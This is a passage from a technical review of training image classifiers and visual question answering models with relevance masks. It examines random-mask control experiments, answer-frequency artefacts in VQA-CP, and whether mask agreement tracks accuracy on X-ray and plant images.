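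RES had a clearer advantage with very little data. With only 10 or 20 training pictures from the men/women task, RES still did better than training without masks, while GRADIA and HAICS did worse. Gao and colleagues suspect that the older methods overfit to errors in the marks. That is plausible, but they didn't train any model on corrected masks or introduce a known error, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad edges from those of missing regions. The tolerance doesn't seem to matter much, since RES-L beat the network without masks at every value tested from 0 to 0.3.

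The paper also proves a bound on the sum of RES's prediction loss and mask loss on new data. The theorem doesn't compare training with and without masks, so it can't show that the masks make predictions more accurate.

### Masks from a segmentation model, from brightness and from the classifier

A program can make the masks so that nobody has to draw them. One option is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which divides any picture into regions without any information about the classification task. Hong and colleagues object that these regions can be irrelevant. In one of their examples, a photograph of dogs, SAM's mask mostly covers the surroundings.

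Their alternative, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, along with the classifier. Let *f* be the classifier's probability for the correct label. The masker looks for a mask *M* that makes this difference as close to 1 as possible:

$$f\big(x\odot M\big)-f\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)$$

The first term is the probability when the classifier receives only the masked part of the picture *x*, and the second is the probability when it receives only the rest. Two more terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier trains alone for 200 steps, and then the two networks take turns for another 100. On its turns, the classifier learns to predict the label while matching its Grad-CAM map to the current mask. It also trains on blends of two pictures from the same class, whose maps should blend in the same way.

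The masker isn't told which evidence is legitimate. If the classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, the tag alone gives a high probability and the rest of the picture a low one, so the best mask is the tag. Matching the attribution map to this mask would strengthen the shortcut. ALIGN may still help by removing weak or noisy cues, but it can't replace a person who knows that the tag is misleading.

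In their first test, Hong and colleagues obscured everything outside the mask with noise and ran trained classifiers on the resulting images. An ordinary network scored 80.0% on VOC pictures with SAM's masks and 85.9% with the masker's. This suggests that SAM's masks leave out useful evidence, though the test is also close to what the masker was trained to do. Volunteers comparing the two kinds of mask preferred the masker's 149 times and SAM's 115 times, a fairly modest difference.

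The more relevant experiment varies the masks used in training. It covers the four photo collections in VLCS, a benchmark with five classes, and four camera locations in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs with ten classes. One variant uses SAM's masks, another uses each pixel's brightness as the mask, and a third has no mask loss. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with ordinary training for comparison.

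| Test set | Ordinary | No mask loss | SAM | Brightness | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.89 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 76.35 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
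| Location 46 | 72.69 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.47 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |
| Average | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 84.2 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that external masks (SAM's and the brightness masks) improve performance over having no mask loss. Their accuracy and AUC figures do not support this. SAM's masks lower accuracy on all four VLCS collections. On Terra Incognita, they raise it at locations 38 and 100 and lower it at 43 and 46. Brightness masks raise accuracy on four of the eight test sets and lower it on the other four. AUC rises on four of the eight with SAM's masks and on three with brightness masks.

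Brightness masks also beat SAM's masks on six of the eight test sets, although brightness doesn't indicate where the object is. On VOC, their score is within 0.01 points of the learned masks' score. So a gain over training without masks doesn't show that a mask marks the right pixels.

The learned masks do better, with higher accuracy than training without the mask loss on six test sets and an average gain of 1.4 points. But all 32 of the "no mask loss" results, including AUC and two scores for the explanations, are identical to those of DRE, one of the six methods that Hong and colleagues compare with ALIGN. This may be because ALIGN's blending step is based on DRE, so removing the mask loss may leave almost the same method. But if the numbers come from DRE's own run, the comparison may also reflect other differences between ALIGN and DRE.

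Some of the differences could also be due to chance. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 pictures, a fifth of them for testing, or about 550 per location. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The gain of 6.3 points at location 38 is probably real, but many of the others are too small to interpret on their own.

If the learned masks make a classifier ignore the background, they should help most when the background changes. Hong and colleagues tested this by training on one collection and testing on another. On VLCS, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 pairs and averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. On Terra Incognita, it had the highest accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairs. Its average there was 31.8%, slightly above the 31.1% for ordinary training but below the averages of three other methods, none of which used masks from outside the model. Moving a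 wildlife camera changes the whole background, so this result gives little support to the idea that the masks separate the animal from its surroundings. The cross-collection tests don't include the SAM or brightness variants.

### Which defects matter

An oversized mask does little harm if the loss allows attribution to fall anywhere inside the mask. With the *L*₁ loss, the same mask lowers mask agreement because the model has to spread its attribution over background. Under either loss, the extra margin can still contain a shortcut. Rao and colleagues found that an unguided network used people as evidence for bicycles, and a loose box around a bicycle will often include the rider.

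A mask that is too small is probably worse, but there is less evidence for this. None of these experiments on photographs shrank a mask on purpose. The half masks on the decoy pictures covered part of a shortcut, which is a different problem from leaving out real evidence, and the variance argument shows only what the best possible predictor would lose. RES was designed for masks that miss evidence, but its results don't isolate the effect of those omissions. The gaps can be very large in medical imaging, where annotators often outline only a few slices of a three-dimensional scan. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) fills in the missing slices with a generative model and gives uncertain ones less weight.

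Some of SAM's masks were irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty. ALIGN's mask loss is a cross-entropy that rewards attribution inside the mask and penalises it outside. A mask on the surroundings therefore rewards attribution to the wrong pixels and penalises it on the object, while a nearly empty mask penalises attribution almost everywhere. This probably explains some of the accuracy lost with SAM's masks. Masks derived from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, are at least based on a description of what to find.

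A mask can also outline the object perfectly and still be wrong for the task. Waterbirds-100 shows this well, because the training labels don't reveal whether the task is to identify the bird or the background. Rao and colleagues trained models for both tasks with the same boxes. For the bird task the mask was the inside of the box, and for the background task it was the outside. These are the results for the B-cos network with the energy loss at the input:

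| Test picture | Mask on the bird | No guidance | Mask on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water: answers "land" | 40.4% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Waterbird on land: answers "water" | 56.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |

Moving the mask from the bird to the background made the network follow the bird less often, by about 11 points in the first row and 19 in the second. This is good evidence that masks can give a network information that the labels can't. It also means that a precise outline of the bird would mislead a network that was supposed to identify the habitat.

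The scene task of Gao and colleagues may contain a real example. In one natural scene, the network trained without masks responded mainly to the water's surface, while RES moved the map to a wild animal, which they describe as more accurate. But their natural scenes include ponds and waterfalls, so water may be at least as good a reason as the animal for calling a picture natural.

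## Control experiments with irrelevant and random regions

If a correction raises accuracy by directing the model to the right pixels, directing it to the wrong pixels should raise accuracy less. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with only the regions changed. CDEP's gain from arbitrary masks on the decoy digits and the brightness masks that Hong and colleagues tried suggest that some gains don't depend on where the evidence is. The best-known such experiments come from visual question answering, where the network usually chooses its answer from a long list.

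### A test that reverses the common answers

The answers to many of these questions are easy to guess without the picture, because some answers are much more common than others. VQA-CP ("changing priors") is a benchmark designed to expose such guessing. It groups the questions from an older collection, VQA v2, by their first few words and their answer, and assigns each whole group to either training or test. Answers that are common in training therefore tend to be rare in the test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test.

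Researchers took high test accuracy as a sign that a network uses the picture, but there are other ways to get it. Suppose the answer is "no" to 80% of the training questions and 20% of the test questions:

| How the network answers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80% | 20% |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 20% | 80% |
| From the picture, with one mistake in five | 80% | 80% |

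A network that switches from answering "no" to guessing gains 30 points on the test without using the image. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that the real benchmark, VQA-CP, has the same weakness. Random answers drawn from the reversed training frequencies were right on 83.25% of the yes/no questions, compared with 42.98% for a trained network. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings on the test questions, which can unintentionally favour methods that exploit the reversed frequencies.

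### HINT and SCR

HINT, one of the methods in the decoy comparison, was originally a method for this task. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied it to UpDn, a standard network at the time. In UpDn, an object detector proposes regions of the picture, and the network combines their features with the question. HINT therefore needs an importance score for each region instead of a mask over pixels. It computes this score from maps that people made by sharpening blurred photographs, comparing the average value inside the region's box with the average outside it.

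The network's own importance for a region *r*, written *α*ᵣ, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. HINT finds every pair of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders, and adds up the differences:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{(r,r')\ \text{misranked}}\left|\alpha_r-\alpha_{r'}\right|$$

Training adds this to the usual loss for correct answers. Human maps covered only about 6% of the data, yet accuracy on VQA-CP rose by about 7 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the rise to better grounding, meaning that the network relies more on the parts of the picture that matter for the question.

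SCR, which Wu and Mooney introduced in the same year, penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, so it doesn't need an exact ranking. It also penalises the network when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, fine-tuned a trained UpDn network with each method, using four kinds of importance score. One was the human score *h*. Another was its inverse, 1 − *h*, which makes the least relevant region the most important. The other two were random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed for the whole of training or redrawn after every pass through the data. Without any correction, the network scored 84.0% on the VQA-CP training questions and 40.1%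 on the test. These are the averages of five runs for the corrected versions:

| Importance scores | HINT: training | HINT: test | SCR: training | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverse of human | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The whole gain of 8 or 9 points remains when the regions are irrelevant or random. Shrestha and colleagues tested the differences by dividing the test questions into 5,000 subsets and comparing the versions' average accuracy on them. Every comparison with the uncorrected network gave a *p*-value of 0.0 after rounding, while comparisons between versions of the same method gave values of 0.3 or more. A high *p*-value doesn't prove that two versions are equal, but versions of the same method differ here by at most 0.2 points.

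A network trained with human scores and one trained with wrong scores were also both right or both wrong on about 89% to 92% of the test questions. For HINT, the three versions with wrong scores agreed with each other more often, on 94% to 97% of the questions, than any of them agreed with the human version. Human and fixed random scores gave different results on about 9% of the questions. Since their overall accuracy is nearly the same, each version must have been right on roughly 4.5% of the questions that the other got wrong. So the human scores changed what the network learned without raising its overall accuracy.

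Shrestha and colleagues then trained without any regions at all. They added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct one:

$$L=\text{BCE}(\hat y,\,y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(\hat y,\,0)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on the test, about the same as HINT or SCR. Training accuracy fell less, to 78.0%.

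### Forgetting the answer frequencies

Their explanation is that all these methods make the network partly forget which answers are common in training. That hurts on the training questions and helps on a test with different frequencies. Accuracy by type of question fits this well:

| Training | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
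| HINT, fixed random | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, fixed random | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without regions, 1% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions, where relying less on common answers helps most. Accuracy barely changes on counting questions, which require finding the objects. The VQA v2 results also fit this explanation. Its training and test questions have similar answer frequencies, so relying less on common answers should not help, and every version of HINT and SCR lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

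The form of HINT's loss helps explain why random scores can have any effect. If the scores are redrawn constantly, any two regions are misranked half the time, so their average contribution to the loss is half of |*α*ᵣ − *α*ᵣ′|, which is lowest when both regions have the same importance. Random scores therefore push the network to spread its sensitivity evenly or to reduce it everywhere. Human scores partly do the same, since the network can lower the loss by shrinking the gap between two misranked regions without putting them in the right order.

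It is less clear how this leads to forgetting. The penalty without regions is puzzling too, because a fully flexible network that minimised it on every question would divide all scores by 1 + *λ*, and the top answer would stay the same. The effect must come from how a real network changes during brief fine-tuning.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a properly grounded model should improve on both the training and the test questions. This is too strict, because a model that stops using a shortcut that works in training should lose some training accuracy, as the two-cue example showed. The better evidence is that accuracy changes in much the same way whether the regions are right or wrong.

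### What the human regions did improve

Although accuracy was equal, the versions trained with human regions were better grounded than all the others. Shrestha and colleagues measured this with an improper-grounding score, the share of correct answers for which the network's most sensitive region isn't among the three most relevant ones. With human regions, the score was still 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR, so most correct answers remained improperly grounded.

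These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a picture has 36 regions, as is common with UpDn, a region chosen at random would miss the top three about 92% of the time. Detected regions also overlap, so a network can fail this test by relying on a slightly different box around the right object. Finally, the score rests on the same assumptions as mask agreement.

The rank correlations between the network's importance scores and people's were all close to zero. For HINT, the correlation rose from 0.01 without correction to about 0.05 with random scores and 0.10 with human ones. For SCR, the inverse scores gave a higher correlation (0.06) than the human ones (0.03), which surprised the researchers.

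SCR's total scores with human and random regions are equal, but the two differ on some types of question. On "other" questions, whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. Random regions made up the difference on yes/no questions, which are the easiest to improve by forgetting. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone. On those, SCR scored about 3 points higher with human regions than with random ones, but less than 1 point higher than with no correction.

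Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, repeated the inverse-region control and got nearly the same result, 47.50% on VQA-CP with human scores and 47.20% with their inverse. They also found the improper-grounding score too blunt, because it looks only at correct answers. A network that finds the right region and still answers wrongly probably isn't using what it found. Their alternative subtracts the share of wrong answers with good grounding from the share of correct answers with good grounding. The difference was about 4 points without correction, 10.3 with human scores and 2.9 with the inverse, so two networks with almost the same accuracy differed clearly in grounding. (Han and colleagues measured grounding with attention weights, not attribution maps.)

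On VQA v2 they report 63.38% with human scores and 60.33% with the inverse. The gap may not be due to the human regions, because the two networks may have been trained differently. The 63.38% matches the published result for HINT, which, according to Shrestha and colleagues, came from fine-tuning on the entire training set. In Shrestha and colleagues' own experiments, which used the same training for both, human scores led the inverse by 1.0 point for HINT and 2.2 points for SCR.

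### VisFIS

A method can fail this control because it makes poor use of the marks, even if the marks contain useful information. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to use them better. They combined the usual loss with four objectives, which hide regions by replacing their features with a constant:

- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly when it receives only the important regions.
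- Uncertainty: when it receives only the unimportant regions, it should give every answer the same probability.
- Invariance: attribution on unimportant regions should be zero, which is close to the idea of the Ross penalty.
- Alignment: the attribution scores should resemble the human importance scores.

The experiments used three collections: computer-drawn scenes (CLEVR-XAI), program-generated questions about photographs (GQA), and photographs with sharpening maps made by people (VQA-HAT). Each had a usual test, with the same answer frequencies as in training, and a shifted test. The shifted questions were not used to choose settings, which avoids a main weakness of the work on VQA-CP. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in percent. "Random hiding" is training that hides different random regions each time and needs no marks.

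| Training | Scenes: usual | Scenes: shifted | GQA: usual | GQA: shifted | VQA-HAT: usual | VQA-HAT: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
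| VisFIS, random marks | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improves accuracy on all six tests, and the gain disappears every time the marks are random. This is good evidence that region marks can teach a network something useful. HINT and SCR show no clear benefit over the networks without marks, in line with the earlier controls. VisFIS's gain is smaller where the marks came from people. Measured against random hiding, it is 1.9 points on the shifted test for VQA-HAT and 4.7 on the scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly.

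Random hiding is a fairer comparison than random marks because random marks harm the model. They hide the same regions of a picture throughout training, often including the evidence, while the model is still trained to give the correct answer. On the shifted scenes, VisFIS with correct marks is 10.5 points ahead of VisFIS with random marks, but more than half of that lead comes from the harm random marks do. Sufficiency training alone raised accuracy from 36.8% to 40.9%, but it beat random hiding, at 39.1%, by only 1.8 points.

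The appendix to *VisFIS* reports a finer control that gives random marks to one objective at a time and correct marks to the other three. Accuracy on the shifted scenes was 43.8% when all four objectives had correct marks. It fell to 36.7% with random marks for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty, but rose slightly to 44.2% for invariance. Correctly marking the irrelevant regions therefore brought no gain for invariance, the objective most like the Ross penalty. The other objectives may already have supplied that information, and the decoy experiments show that such a penalty can work when the shortcut is always in the same place.

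### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

Ying and colleagues also examined whether networks answer more accurately when their attribution maps agree with the marks (plausibility). Across the networks they trained on the scenes, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). VisFIS was more accurate than the network trained without marks but had lower plausibility (22.7 against 28.8 on their scale), so choosing between the two by plausibility would have favored the less accurate network.

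The pattern changes for single predictions. Ying and colleagues sorted the explanations of 4 million predictions by faithfulness, which they measured by hiding regions and recording how the network's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when its explanation fully matched the marks and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Among the least faithful, how well the explanation matched the marks had essentially no relation to accuracy.

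They suggest that marks help by making faithful explanations more plausible, but add that the trends need not be causal. An easy question with one obvious object could produce both a correct answer and a good match. Their other results also weaken the case for using such scores to choose a model. Accuracy on the usual test predicted accuracy on the shifted test with a correlation of 0.863, and adding scores for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance did not improve the prediction (0.852).

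### Missing evidence and tests that don't require it

Another objection to the negative results is that the networks often didn't receive the evidence. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the object detector supplied all the relevant information for only 30% of its GQA training questions. The detector missed or misidentified objects, so the methods rewarded reliance on regions that didn't contain the answer. Marking regions by position alone made this worse, because it labelled an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

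Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training inputs and corrected the marks. On shifted test questions for which the detector had found everything, VisFIS's advantage over training without marks grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. With the same completed inputs, VisFIS scored 68.8% using marks that took content into account and 66.4% using marks based on position. Only the marks changed, so the difference is evidence that their accuracy matters. The corrections didn't consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the relevant objects are harder to identify. The study compares better marks with worse ones rather than with random ones, so it doesn't overturn the results of Shrestha and colleagues.

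In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), the same researchers criticise the tests themselves. If a test required good grounding, a model should give almost no correct answers with bad grounding. On VQA-CP, an uncorrected UpDn network answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% with good grounding. Accuracy on such a test can therefore rise without better grounding, and may not change when grounding improves.

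They built a stricter test by editing the object description that the network receives. The question stays the same, but a cat becomes a dog or a bird, and the correct answer changes with it. On this test, UpDn answered only 3.7% of the questions correctly with bad grounding. Its total accuracy was 16.3%, which rose to 64.4% after training with completed inputs. Random regions would be a more informative control on a test like this, because a model could not pass it just by forgetting the common answers.

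UpDn dates from 2018, and newer work with random controls mostly studies other kinds of training. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that hiding random parts of the image worked better in training a vision-language model than hiding the salient parts. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to classify text from labels accompanied by explanations. Real explanations worked best. Partly scrambled explanations still beat having none, but fully random words did not on several datasets. The benefit there seems to come partly from the explanations' content and partly from the added noise.

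### A matched random-mask arm

These results suggest that any study crediting a gain to marked pixels needs at least three arms: no masks, human masks, and random masks with the same loss. The difference between human and random masks estimates the value of the marks. The difference between random masks and no masks shows the effect of the loss without the human marks, which for HINT on VQA-CP was 8.0 of the 8.1 points. Because random masks can do harm, as they did in VisFIS, a model trained with human masks should also beat the best one trained without masks.

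The random arm has to use the same pictures as the human arm. Teney and colleagues point out that the questions with human maps are a biased subset, with answer frequencies closer to those of the VQA-CP test, so fine-tuning on them could help regardless of the regions. The random masks should also match the human ones in size and shape, and each arm needs equally careful tuning and several runs. For photographs, a simple method is to swap the human masks between pictures. Swapping preserves people's preference for the centre, so a swapped mask will sometimes cover the right object by accident and make the human marks look less valuable than they are.

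Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy beside test accuracy. Accuracy on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set is better still, because a network can memorise the questions it trains on. Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 such questions and tested a simple penalty that discourages correct answers when the picture is replaced by a random one. The penalty raised test accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4% but lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 64.7% to 54.2%. In the yes/no example, a model that always answers "yes" and a model that reads the picture but makes one mistake in five both score 80% on the test. They differ only under the training frequencies, where the first scores 20% and the second 80%.

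## Trials on medical images and photographs: mask agreement against accuracy

If the marked pixels are the right reasons, a model that matches the mask better should usually predict better on real images. Researchers have tested this on leaves, X-rays, ultrasound scans, pets, flowers and glass bottles. Correction changed the attribution maps in most of these trials, often by a lot. Accuracy sometimes improved too, but one of the largest gains came with a worse match to the mask.

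### Sugar beet leaves

The plant-disease study by Schramowski and colleagues is the best early example of a correction that worked. The researchers cut discs from healthy and infected sugar beet leaves, laid them on nutrient gel and photographed them on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera. This type of camera records many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network separated the two groups with 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected samples.

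The researchers found this suspicious for such a hard task, and Grad-CAM maps showed the reason. The network responded to the leaf in healthy samples but to the gel in infected ones, even when the spots were easy to see. The gel reflected light differently in the two groups. Since the plant physiologist had ruled out the whole background, the irrelevance mask covered everything except the leaf. The researchers then retrained the network with the Ross penalty on its last convolutional layer.

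They had no test pictures in which the gel gave no clue to the class, so they replaced the background in the existing pictures with a uniform colour. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test pictures | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole picture | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy. The correction lowered accuracy by 4 points when the gel still indicated the class and raised it by 6 or 32 points when it didn't, the same pattern as in the two-cue example. The researchers had chosen the penalty strength by looking at the maps, so good maps were partly guaranteed. The edited pictures are better evidence because they test whether the prediction depends on the gel.

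The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the gel a little, or its accuracy may have dropped because the flat backgrounds were unfamiliar.

The same method failed on ordinary colour versions of the pictures. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, and none produced acceptable maps in all five runs. They explain that the hyperspectral network, when penalised for using the shortcut, could switch to differences in the leaf tissue at wavelengths beyond the visible range, which the colour pictures don't contain.

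### Counting crosses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to test whether models that generalise well have attribution maps on the relevant anatomy. They expected to find that they do. They compared five ways of using relevance masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training picture. The network is then tested on whole pictures.
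- ActDiff penalises the network if its internal representation of a whole picture differs from that of the shuffled version.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two representations apart, and trains the classifier to make that impossible.
- GradMask penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two classes' scores.
- The Ross loss penalises input gradients everywhere outside the mask.

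The first trial used 500 artificial training pictures containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. A small box appeared in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two, so its position revealed the answer. The validation and test pictures had the corners swapped. A network that uses the box gets an AUC of 0, because it ranks every pair of one-cross and two-cross test pictures the wrong way round.

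The ordinary network relied on the box. Networks trained with masks of the crosses learned the real task under masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial method. GradMask and the Ross loss stopped the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best possible accuracy. Across all the trained networks, a higher IoU went with a higher AUC, as the theory of right reasons predicts.

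There was one exception even here. After masked training, the network generalised well, but its average map still highlighted the box.

### Enlarged hearts

Viviano and colleagues then tried two tasks with real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart came from PadChest and most of the healthy ones came from the NIH. The validation and test sets had the opposite mix, so a network that relied on recognising the source would do badly.

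Earlier networks trained on these collections had often highlighted the patient's shoulder, so the mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the picture. It did not outline the heart. It only excluded areas thought to be irrelevant, and much of what lies inside the circle is not evidence either.

The table gives averages over ten runs. IoU comes from integrated gradients, and "balanced" means that both collections supplied equal shares of each class.

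| Training | AUC, mix reversed | IoU, mix reversed | AUC, balanced | IoU, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Ross loss | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

With the mix reversed, agreement and AUC rose together for ActDiff and GradMask, but the AUC gains were small, about 1.6 standard errors for ActDiff and about 2.2 for GradMask. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its IoU rose only slightly with integrated gradients and fell with the other two explanation methods. On the balanced data, GradMask raised IoU by 0.06 and AUC by only 0.01.

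Two of the low figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work. Tuning gave the Ross loss a weight of 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so it barely acted as a penalty. ActDiff's poor result on balanced data came from a weight that was too high. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller weights, its AUC returned to 0.93.

The IoU values should also be compared with chance. Viviano and colleagues selected the map's strongest pixels, as many as the mask contained, and compared the two regions. A circle touching all four edges covers 79% of a square picture, so randomly placed pixels would score about 0.65, higher than any network's score in the table. For a circle covering half the picture, the random score would be 0.33. An improvement in IoU here shows that attribution moved away from the edges, but not necessarily to the heart.

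### Pneumonia

In the second task, the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, front to back or back to front. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images were taken in one direction, while in the validation and test sets most were taken in the other. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

| Training | AUC, views reversed | IoU, views reversed | AUC, balanced | IoU, balanced |
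|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Ross loss | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance, so the ordinary network relied heavily on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, while IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. IoU also fell with the other two explanation methods, although the paper's discussion describes a small rise. Choosing a network by the IoU of its maps would have meant rejecting the most accurate one.

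GradMask's IoU rose, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. This may still be partial progress, because a network that had stopped using the view but learned little about pneumonia would score about 0.5.

On the balanced data, none of the methods beat ordinary training, and masked training lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.50. The network may have lost useful evidence outside the boxes, or the shuffling may have created a new shortcut. Healthy pictures have no pneumonia to box, so unless they were given invented boxes, the shuffling would differ between the classes in training but not in the test.

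The masks may not have caused ActDiff's large gain either. In the search that allowed much smaller weights, the chosen penalty weight was about 10⁻¹², which is practically zero, and AUC was still 0.71. Viviano and colleagues suspect that small boxes make even a tiny weight powerful. But that search also chose a learning rate almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, and this seems a likelier cause. (The ordinary network's search covered the same range of learning rates, so the question remains open.)

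The results also depended on the validation pictures. In the main experiments, Viviano and colleagues used validation pictures with the reversed mix to set the penalty weights and decide when to stop training, which gave the methods information about the shift. They repeated the trial with validation pictures that resembled the training set and set every penalty weight to 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff's test AUC was 0.33, compared with 0.37 without masks. On enlarged hearts, masked training and GradMask kept their advantage, at 0.78 and 0.74 against 0.64.

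### Why better predictions didn't need better maps

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it at test time. They also point out that their methods can't remove a shortcut that lies inside the mask. This probably matters for pneumonia, because the view changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network can detect the view from pixels inside the boxes. Colour casts on garments pose the same problem.

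They conclude that attribution maps are a doubtful way to tell whether a model has learned the wrong thing. Across the individual X-ray networks, IoU and AUC had no clear positive relationship. But the pneumonia data could easily have hidden one, because IoU can't distinguish good networks from bad ones when all the maps score close to chance. If the boxes cover a tenth of the picture, a random map scores about 0.05, and with the views reversed every network scored between 0.02 and 0.08.

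Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that they used small samples and large shifts in a medical setting, and they don't rule out a relationship between agreement and accuracy elsewhere. But their results show that a rise or fall in agreement doesn't prove that predictions got better or worse.

### Outlines of pets, flowers and tumours

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, are much more optimistic about masks. They argue that segmentation masks, which outline an object exactly, have usually been checked by people and so reliably show the regions that distinguish the classes. However, checking an outline confirms where a cat is, not which parts of it distinguish its breed. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a model should use the whole object or only part of it, and they choose the whole object.

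Their method, also called CAMAL, adds this loss to ordinary training:

$$L=\beta-\alpha$$

where *α* is the average value of the Grad-CAM map inside the mask and *β* is the average outside. The map's values lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest when the map is 1 on the whole object and 0 elsewhere. They criticise losses that only penalise attribution outside the mask, because these don't react when the map shrinks to part of the object. That is a flaw only if the right reason is the entire object.

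Hundal and colleagues compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with training on regions derived from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. They got these regions from a Grad-CAM map of CLIP for each picture, so that nobody had to annotate the pictures. Petryk (2022) used language for the same purpose in *On Guiding Visual Attention With Language Specification*. Hundal and colleagues found that some CLIP regions were fragmented and others fell on the background.

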